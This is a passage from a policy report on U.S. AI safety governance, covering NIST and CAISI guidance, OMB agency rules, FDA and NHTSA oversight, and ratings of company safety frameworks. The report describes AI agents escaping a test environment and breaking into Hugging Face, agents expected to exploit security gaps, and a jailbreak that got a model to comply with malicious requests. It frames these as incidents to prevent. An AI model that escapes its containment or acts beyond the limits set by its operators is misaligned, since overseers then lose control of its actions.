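NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to the online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The instruction most clearly affects the category Govern 3, on workforce diversity, and may also affect Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of training. Neither has much to do with testing for dangerous abilities. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment.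 The draft keeps the four functions, and version 1.0 remains the finished text until NIST completes the new one.

### Guidance on generative AI and misuse

A "profile" adapts the general framework to one technology or sector. NIST is planning one for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and published a concept note for it in April 2026. The Generative AI Profile, AI 600-1, has been final since July 26, 2024. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, including help with chemical and biological weapons and confidently stated falsehoods, and suggests actions under the framework's subcategories. Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) reported that NIST finalized two other documents the same day. One of them, SP 800-218A, extends NIST's advice on secure software development to AI models, including protecting weights and checking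 training data for tampering.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1, is the NIST document closest to a developer's safety protocol. It is the second public draft, still unfinished, of guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, on the risk that people will deliberately use a model to cause harm. The draft has seven objectives: identify the risk, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor for misuse, and disclose how the company does all this. The objectives are divided into 20 practices, each with recommendations and a list of records that would show what the developer did.

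Practice 1.2, for instance, is to write threat profiles before training begins. A profile describes the attacker, the harm, the chain of tasks that leads to it, and the tasks where the model would help. For Tern 5, the attacker might be a biology graduate. The model could help fix failed laboratory procedures but not buy materials, so the staff would know to test its ability to fix procedures and would know that buying materials is a barrier outside the model.

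The draft recommends that evaluators get the best performance they can from the model, fine-tuning it if necessary, and allow for any remaining gap between their own resources and an attacker's. If a red team (testers who play the attacker) works on a harmless substitute task, that task should be at least as easy as the real one, because failure at it then suggests that the real one is also out of reach. When a developer relies on keeping a model confidential and learns that theft has become more likely, it should "adjust or halt further development" until it has the danger under control.

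Other parts of the draft leave the hard choice to the company. The institute suggests a "margin of safety" between the risk a developer measures before release and the risk it will accept, because attackers keep learning after the release. The margin should be larger when the harm is more serious or the estimate is less certain. Tern Labs had a limit of 0.5% for dangerous requests that got through, and it measured 0.35%. The draft doesn't help it decide whether that gap is wide enough or whether 0.5% was a sensible limit.

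The guidance is also narrow, covering only the risk a model adds to existing tools and excluding accidental harm. It mostly leaves out models that pursue their own aims during training. In ITIF's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked for the first draft to include a way to report misuse after release and to address networks of AI systems in which misuse can spread. The second draft includes a practice on reporting misuse incidents, though the developer decides which events to report.

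Comments on that draft closed on March 15, 2025. The draft cited Executive Order 14110 as part of its basis, but Trump revoked the order within days of the draft's publication. In December 2025, Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still listed the draft as "processing consultation", and a year later NIST's list of the center's work included no final version.

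### Guidance on testing

CAISI has published more on evaluation than on any other part of a protocol. Its first draft of AI 800-2, released on January 30, 2026, covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three groups of practices: choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose of the test, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. The guidance is meant for the technical staff who run such tests. Comments closed on March 31, and AI 800-2 remains a draft. In one response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers described their work on how reliably AI agents perform.

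AI 800-3 deals with the statistics. A score of 66% on 200 questions describes those 200 questions, but a developer usually wants to know how the model would do on all questions of that kind. The NIST report recommends a family of methods called generalized linear mixed models, which treat the questions as a sample and estimate how hard each one is. In a simple version,

log [p / (1 − p)] = a − d

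where p is the chance of a correct answer, a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%, and if ability is one unit higher, it is about 73%. The researchers tried the approach on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. They found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that did without such a model. That would have been useful to Tern Labs when its margin of error straddled the warning line, but it would not have told the company where to draw the line.

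Benchmarks can't measure uplift. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801) covers studies such as Tern's trial with 60 graduates. CAISI released the draft on November 24, 2026.

NIST has also started to supply tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the agency's AI Technology Evaluation program grades models in selected areas on data that NIST does not release. Because the answers are unpublished, a developer cannot have trained a model on them. OpenAI had worried that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench might reflect training on published answers.

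### Guidance on security, monitoring and incidents

NIST has written about computer security for decades, and its advice on AI security mostly adapts that work. The Cyber AI Profile applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI systems, to the use of AI in defense, and to attacks that use AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* dates the preliminary draft to December 16, 2025. NIST planned to use comments on it to write an initial public draft. NIST is also preparing overlays, which select and adjust items from its catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, for particular kinds of AI system. These were still in progress in January 2026, when NIST scheduled a workshop to report on them.

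The center held three workshops on monitoring in 2025 and reviewed the literature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sets out the gaps, barriers and open questions. The report is final, but it sets no practices. For advice, a developer has to go back to the unfinished AI 800-1, which suggests cheap automated scanning followed by human review, the arrangement Tern Labs arrived at.

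Guidance on incidents moved faster after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In October 2026 the center published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The break-in fits that definition. A break-in by an agent that an outsider had tricked with hidden instructions would not, because the agent would have been following somebody's orders. The thirty harmless-looking questions from Tern's user were misuse, which AI 800-1 covers. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that came close to being a control incident.

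The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Developers should limit each agent to the access its task requires, route any network traffic through a monitored gateway, and search thoroughly for ways an agent could copy model weights. NIST, NSA and CISA advise them to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" weak points in security. Before restarting an agent after an incident, the developer should verify and strengthen its containment. The practices include notifying the government, but the agencies leave a common severity score for future work, so two companies may rate the same event differently.

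NIST is preparing more guidance. Over 400 people attended its workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists two pieces of future work, an update of SP 800-61, its general incident guide, and new resources for model developers. CAISI also has an initiative to let AI agents act securely for their users and work with one another's systems. A related draft (NIST, 2026), dated November 9 and open for comment until December 18, classifies attacks on agents and the defenses against them, which provides a common vocabulary for later standards.

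### How much of a protocol the guidance covers

In the table below, "detailed" means a technical team could follow the guidance step by step. "General" means NIST names an outcome or a few considerations and leaves the method to the developer. "Absent" would mean NIST gives no guidance.

| Protocol component | Main NIST guidance | Coverage | What a developer must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | AI RMF, Map 1.5; AI 800-1 (draft), objectives 1 and 2 | General | Which level of ability is dangerous |
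| Evaluation | AI 800-1 (draft), objective 4; AI 800-2 (draft); AI 800-3; SP 2400-801 (draft) | Detailed | Which tests to run, and what score is too high |
| Safeguards | AI 800-1 (draft), practices 4.2 and 5.1 | Detailed for misuse | The highest acceptable failure rate |
| Weight security | AI 800-1 (draft), objective 3; SP 800-218A | General | Which attackers the defenses should stop |
| Release decision | AI RMF, Manage 1.1; AI 800-1 (draft), practice 5.3 | General | Who can block a release, and on what evidence |
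| Monitoring | AI RMF, Manage 4.1; AI 800-1 (draft), practice 6.1 | General | How much misuse to catch, and how fast |
| Incidents | Joint practices of October 2026; AI 800-1 (draft), practices 6.2 and 7.3 | Detailed for training and evaluation | How severe an event is |
| Governance | AI RMF, Govern | General | How independent the safety staff are |

NIST guidance addresses every component at least in part, but every row has an entry in the last column, and the companies' own frameworks differ most on these decisions. AI 800-1, which is a draft, appears in seven of the eight rows. If NIST let it lapse, coverage of safeguards, weight security and monitoring would shrink to little more than the general framework and ordinary computer security guidance.

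### Why NIST sets no pass marks

NIST deliberately designed its guidance this way. Congress had asked for a voluntary resource, and NIST wrote in its roadmap for the AI RMF that it wanted the framework to be "non-sector specific, and use-case agnostic", and flexible enough for organizations of every size. A 0.5% error rate might be excellent for a chatbot that recommends films but unacceptable for one that checks drug doses, so a single limit for both would be useless.

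The immature science of testing makes it hard to set a pass mark for frontier models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute called its own methods "still nascent". A model that does well on a simple benchmark may fail at the realistic version of the task. Testers often lack an attacker's time, money or specialist knowledge, and rehearsing a full attack could be dangerous or unethical. Safeguards break easily, and testers have few ways to judge whether they would hold up in real conditions. A pass mark set on such tests could encourage developers to train for the test, and it could soon be obsolete, as Tern's was when its next model answered 97% of the biology questions correctly.

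A company can follow all this guidance and still accept a great deal of risk, like the bank with the 5% tolerance. Customers who are harmed may leave or sue, but when the harm would fall on the public at large, the company is choosing a level of risk for people who have no say in it.

NIST's scientific argument answers only part of this. Better tests would tell a developer more exactly how likely its model is to help someone make a weapon, but they would not settle how likely is too likely. That is a political judgment, and a measurement institute with no regulatory power is poorly placed to make it. NIST could still be more specific without setting a pass mark. It could, for example, ask every developer to publish the tolerance it chose, in a common form, so that outsiders could compare them. AI 800-1 comes near to this. Its list of records includes the basis for deciding that a release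 was "within the organization's risk tolerances", and it advises developers to share such records, "as appropriate", with other developers, deployers and others in the supply chain. But it offers no common form for stating a tolerance, and its advice on public transparency reports does not mention tolerances. (Whether a law should turn such records into a duty is a separate matter, and some statutes already refer to NIST's documents.)

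There is little evidence on how the guidance works in practice. NIST's main *AI Risk Management Framework* page points to examples from organizations that have used the framework, but gives no figures on how many have, which subcategories they chose or whether they had fewer failures afterwards. No independent study appears to provide these figures either. Volunteered examples are a poor substitute because companies whose efforts failed have little reason to share them.

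Indirect evidence suggests that many organizations struggle to turn general guidance into daily work. *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, a reference guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) for organizations that want to adopt AI safely, draws on more than 1,200 resources, so documents are evidently not scarce. Yet the guide finds that organizations under pressure to adopt AI often lack practical advice on how to do it well.

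### CAISI's evaluations, budget and future

CAISI also tests models, and its published results show that outside evaluations can add to a company's own. In September 2025, it compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with leading American ones. When a common jailbreak was used, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI has since evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro (in April 2026) and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. It has also worked with its British counterpart.

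All the models named on NIST's list since 2025 are Chinese. Their developers publish the weights, so the center can test them in depth without the agreements it needs for closed American models. But published tests of Chinese models don't show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards work, and those companies' models have far more American users.

The center has only about $10 million a year for this range of work. It also has no statute of its own, so a commerce secretary can rename or reorganize it, as Lutnick did in 2025.

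A House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would write the center into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in total, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center may hire.

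The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure, so the disagreement was mainly about timing. He did not want a fight over money to endanger the bill, and promised to settle the amount later. Like the other AI bills that cleared committee that summer, the bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte admitted that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money" the center needs. The amount depends partly on whether Congress wants the center to keep writing guidance and testing a few models a year, or to examine every frontier model before release.

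## Which federal safety rules already bind AI in agencies, medicine and cars?

NIST's guidance is voluntary for developers, but some federal rules on AI are binding. Federal agencies that use AI must follow instructions from the president's budget office, companies need permission before they sell medical AI devices, and companies that build or run self-driving cars must report crashes.

### AI in federal agencies

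The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for most of the government's own AI. Its director, Russell Vought, issued the current rules on April 3, 2025, in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration but kept many of its safety practices. The rules cover independent regulators as well as ordinary departments, but not national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the risk practices.

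Those practices apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who receives benefits. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. For every high-impact use, the agency must:

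- test the system before using it, if necessary by sending questions to a vendor's product and studying the answers
- write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights
- monitor the system for harm and for changes in its performance
- train the staff who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer the people it affects a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
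- let users and the public give feedback

Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and a named official must sign it to accept the risk. Like the AI RMF, the memorandum sets no pass mark. But it gave agencies 365 days to document these practices and required them to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply.

Small, short pilots are exempt from the practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a practice for a particular system after finding that following it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

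Agencies' inventories of their AI uses are the best evidence of how the rules are working. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses among the roughly 3,600 that agencies reported for 2025. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. But agencies had to publish the inventories by January 28, before the compliance deadline, and a blank entry does not prove that a required test wasn't done. The totals are also rough. Brookings found that reported uses grew by 69% in a year, while GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the growth at 105% because it used a lower total for 2024.

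The deadline for federal agencies to meet AI risk management requirements passed on April 3, 2026. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include software that helps review colonoscopies. It had moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed no completed independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Energy Department removed the high-impact label from some systems. The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security (DHS) had posted no update.

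Even this patchy record is an improvement on 2024, when 206 of the 227 uses that agencies had identified as affecting rights or safety received extensions of up to a year, as MeriTalk reported. The threat of having to shut down a system led some agencies to finish the work or retire the system, and a national law could include the same threat. But the threat also gave agencies a reason to decide that a system was not high-impact.

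#### The "principal basis" test

Agencies presumed that 110 AI uses were high-impact but then decided they were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many agencies argued that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across two years and found that 32 systems had lost their risk label, including nine law enforcement systems at the Justice Department. Most systems kept the label and eight gained it, so agencies have not abandoned the category, but its definition leaves them a lot of discretion.

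The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, used that latitude in August 2026 when it advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and logic behind an AI recommendation before adopting it has supplied a separate justification for the decision. It wanted to help "overly cautious" agencies that were treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, replied that summaries and recommendations about a candidate can strongly affect the outcome even when a person makes the decision.

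Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. OPM acknowledges this, and its argument depends on how thorough the human review is. Suppose a program ranks 500 applicants and a manager carefully reads the top 20 files. The manager may have made an independent decision about those 20, but the program's ranking was the only basis for rejecting the other 480. By OPM's reasoning, the system would be high-impact for them, yet an agency that looked only at the final choice could easily miss this.

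Careful review also takes staff. In October 2026, an Agriculture Department technology official said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency in that position can't rely on human review both to exempt a system and to make it safe.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether an AI system is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would cover more systems, including some trivial ones, so lawmakers who adopted it would probably need to set lighter duties for low-stakes decisions. But officials would have less opportunity to exempt a risky system by defining it as outside the rules.

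#### Who can grant an exception

Agencies have seldom used waivers so far. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department had waived independent review of a document search tool. The department had labeled the tool not high-impact, so the waiver was apparently unnecessary.

DHS has since given itself broader powers. Its updated directive, which took effect in September 2026, lets the chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on uses such as improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) that the officer can lift a ban indefinitely, without telling Congress or the public and without an independent check by the department's privacy or civil rights staff. The directive requires waivers to be consistent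 with law and government-wide policy, so M-25-21's reporting rules should still apply to high-impact systems. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, a part of DHS, said its use of AI remains subject to governance and reporting requirements.

M-25-21 also gives the chief AI officer two conflicting jobs, to "champion" the agency's AI goals and to decide when a safety practice can be waived. A statute could move waiver decisions to an inspector general or another office that gains nothing from a launch, and make every waiver expire unless that office renews it.

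Inspectors general already find problems that agencies miss. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact AI uses in its inventory, but its inspector general later concluded that the agency needed to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Congress's auditing office, GAO (2026), compared OMB's guidance with ten privacy challenges that experts had identified and called for more direction to agencies.

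Members of the public have little power to enforce any of this. By its own terms, M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so if a faulty system denies someone a benefit, that person would have to go to court under another law. A future OMB director can also replace the memorandum, as Vought replaced the last one.

### AI in medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a product off the market. OMB and NIST have no such power over frontier models. Software that diagnoses or treats disease generally counts as a medical device, and its maker usually needs the FDA's permission to sell it, which it can get by three main routes. 510(k) clearance requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. De Novo review is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for the highest-risk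 devices.

Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, which often requires no new clinical trial, so the evidence for them can be thin. In a 2021 *Nature Medicine* paper, Eric Wu and colleagues reviewed 130 AI devices and found that 126 had undergone only retrospective studies, in which researchers run the software on old patient data. Such a study can show that a program reads stored scans well, but not how doctors will use it or whether patients will benefit. In January 2025 the FDA responded to some of these concerns by asking makers, in draft guidance, for more detail on their data, performance across patient groups, and monitoring after release.

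AI creates a further problem because its makers often want to retrain it. Requiring a new application for every significant change could make hospitals wait months for an improvement, but requiring none could let a company win clearance for one model and sell another. In December 2022 Congress authorized predetermined change control plans. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that these plans let a maker carry out preapproved changes without separate authorization for each one. The FDA finalized its guidance on the plans in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August.

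In its plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.

Suppose a company wants to sell a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans. For its FDA application, the company tests the program on 1,500 scans, 300 of which show bleeding. The program finds 270 of the 300 (90%) and raises a false alarm on 144 of the other 1,200 scans (12%). The company wants to retrain the program every year on scans from more hospitals. Under its plan, each new version must find at least 270 bleeds and raise no more than 144 false alarms on a test of the same size. The FDA authorizes the device with this plan.

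A year later, the retrained program finds 279 bleeds and raises 132 false alarms. The company updates the label, records the test and releases the new version without another application. The next version finds 285 bleeds but raises 180 false alarms, so it fails the test and the company can't release it under the plan. The company then decides that the program should look for tumors too, and has to apply again because the plan doesn't cover that use. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission, and that labeling and quality duties continue to apply.

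The plan depends on the quality of its tests. With 300 positive scans, a version whose true detection rate had fallen to 88% would still, by luck, find at least 270 bleeds about one time in six. If the company trained and tested several versions, it would be more likely to release a worse one. A stronger plan would require fresh scans for every test and limit the number of attempts.

The legal obligation comes from the statute and from the FDA's authorization, which covers only the changes in the approved plan. The agency's guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities", according to an FDA statement quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens. Congress wrote the FDA's power into law and left the technical detail to the agency, which can revise it more easily.

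A frontier law could use the same method to deal with companies that rewrite their own frameworks. For example, no regulator had to approve the changes that loosened Anthropic's policy in 2026. Under a change control plan, a developer could retrain a model or replace a classifier as long as the new version passed agreed tests, but it would need permission to loosen the tests. The comparison is limited because a brain scan program has one intended use and a correct answer for each scan, while a general-purpose model has many uses, and its developer may not know in advance which new abilities retraining will produce.

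### Automated vehicles

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report failures on the road. It issued the order under an existing power to demand reports, so it did not need a new statute. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, and the reporting duty runs for three years from April 2025, when NHTSA issued it.

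The order covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, performs the whole driving task, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must pay attention at all times. A named company has to report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended, and if the crash had one of these results:

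| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to the hospital, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Five days | No report for this alone |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report for this alone |
| Less damage, if the automated car was the only vehicle or struck another vehicle or object | 15th of the next month | No report for this alone |

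The reporting period starts when the company receives notice of the crash, even from a news report it has not verified. If a robotaxi company learns on March 3 that one of its cars has hit a cyclist, it must report the crash by March 8. If the car only dented a parked van, the company has until April 15. A late, incomplete or false report can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

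The 2025 amendment gave companies more time to report fatal crashes. They previously had one day, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). NHTSA also dropped monthly reports from companies with nothing to report and most duplicate reports of the same crash. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the order's basic structure survived despite speculation that the agency would repeal it altogether. Dropping empty and duplicate reports does the public little harm. The longer deadline for fatal crashes is harder to defend, since investigators may need to act before a company repairs the car or changes its software.

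#### Crash counts without mileage

When NHTSA first released the data, in June 2022, it had received reports of 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems over about ten months. Tesla accounted for 273 of them. These counts don't show whether Tesla's system was more dangerous than others, because Tesla had many such cars on the road and could collect data from them remotely, while other makers may never learn of a crash unless the owner tells them.

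The order still does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far they drive. If one company reports 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another reports 10 in 1 million, the first has four times as many crashes but only a fifth of the crash rate. The public data would show the crash counts but not the miles. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential, including the description of the crash and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for.

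NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which has data through May 15, 2026, that it has not adjusted the crash counts for miles traveled and that they may not represent all crashes. The agency says the order is meant to alert it to possible defects, which it can then investigate. The reports can serve that purpose without mileage, but the public can't use them to tell whether one company's cars are safer than another's, or whether the cars are getting safer. A law on AI incidents could avoid this problem by requiring each company to report a measure of use, such as the number of conversations or hours of agent activity, along with its incident count.

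#### The Cruise penalties

The order also depends on companies telling the truth. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise reported the collision to NHTSA but left out the dragging.

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty and to submit a plan for better reporting. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that let it avoid trial if it met certain conditions.

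The dragging was the most important fact for a safety investigator because it concerned what the software did after the first impact. A completed form could still have left it out, but officials could check the company's account against the car's video, which showed what had happened. Frontier developers hold similar evidence in their logs, and a duty to report AI incidents would be easier to enforce if it also required them to preserve those logs and hand them over on request. The fines were small for a company backed by General Motors, but California had already taken Cruise's robotaxis off the state's roads by suspending the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

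Crash reports alert NHTSA to a danger only after a crash, when someone may already have been hurt. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (July 2026) reported that the Trump administration was developing new safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

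## What evidence is there that safety protocols work?

NHTSA can count crashes, even though it doesn't know how many miles each company's cars have driven. Nobody has a comparable count for frontier AI. The evidence on safety protocols comes mainly from researchers who grade companies' documents and from companies that report their own failures. It addresses whether companies write good protocols, whether they follow them, and whether following them reduces harm. These are separate questions because a company can ignore a good protocol or follow a weak one. There is more evidence about the documents than about the other two questions, and the least about harm.

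### How good the written frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, is the most detailed grading. It scores the twelve frameworks that companies published after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, using 65 criteria drawn from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. Each framework received a score from 0 to 100% on each criterion, with firm promises scoring higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

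Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, a decision that NIST leaves to developers. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and almost none described a way to look for kinds of danger that nobody had identified yet.

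Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, since aviation took decades to develop its practices, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company does 18% of what safety requires. A more useful reference point is 54%, which a company would score by copying the best existing answer to each criterion. That is three times the typical score. The gap is widest in governance, where a company could score 75% this way but the median is 20%. Companies could close much of that gap without new science, for example by naming an executive responsible for risk, a criterion on which the median score was zero.

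The method gives a company credit for describing a process, whether or not the process is good. For example, a developer gets credit for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study graded Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since rewritten.

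The newer *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades more than documents, rating nine companies on 37 indicators. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. Seven experts gave letter grades based on public material and a company survey, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points. xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (France) failed. On safety frameworks alone, no company got above a B-, and two got an F.

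The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

The institute lets each reviewer decide how much weight to give each indicator and keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't retrace a grade as they can with the SaferAI scores. Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study, which counts only written commitments, but trails it in the index, which also counts research, transparency and conduct. The findings the two share are more reliable than any company's exact rank. Both put Anthropic and OpenAI on top, and both found vague thresholds, little independent auditing and unclear authority to stop a model.

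### Whether companies keep their promises

The fullest compliance study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), is now historical because it covers commitments that companies made to the Biden White House. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence from 16 companies up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero in that area.

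A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof that a company had kept a promise, though it may still have done so. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some of the companies hardly develop models, so the promise about weights barely applied to them. The study also can't show whether the companies would have done the same things without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company had met them.

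There are fewer documented cases of a company breaking a specific promise. One is the round of tests that Anthropic finished three days late. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model in 2025 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share test results. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported the accusation in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 11 days after OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI had published a system card with the model, but a system card does not necessarily contain every assessment a company has promised.

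The most serious accusation is in a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI in November 2026. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes it as a case about deceptive safety claims and dangerous models. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) had escaped. The suit relies on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

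In August, before the suit, OpenAI gave its own account of the Hugging Face break-in in a technical report. It wrote that it had run the tests in an isolated environment and that the agents' actions were unintended, but conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Both sides therefore agree that OpenAI missed warnings, but they disagree about how it learned that it had lost control. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's report says that its own monitoring alerted it and that it then told Hugging Face.

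In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that lawyers disputed whether the EU's AI Act covered such cases. By December 6, the EU was assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

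### The test-environment incidents of 2026

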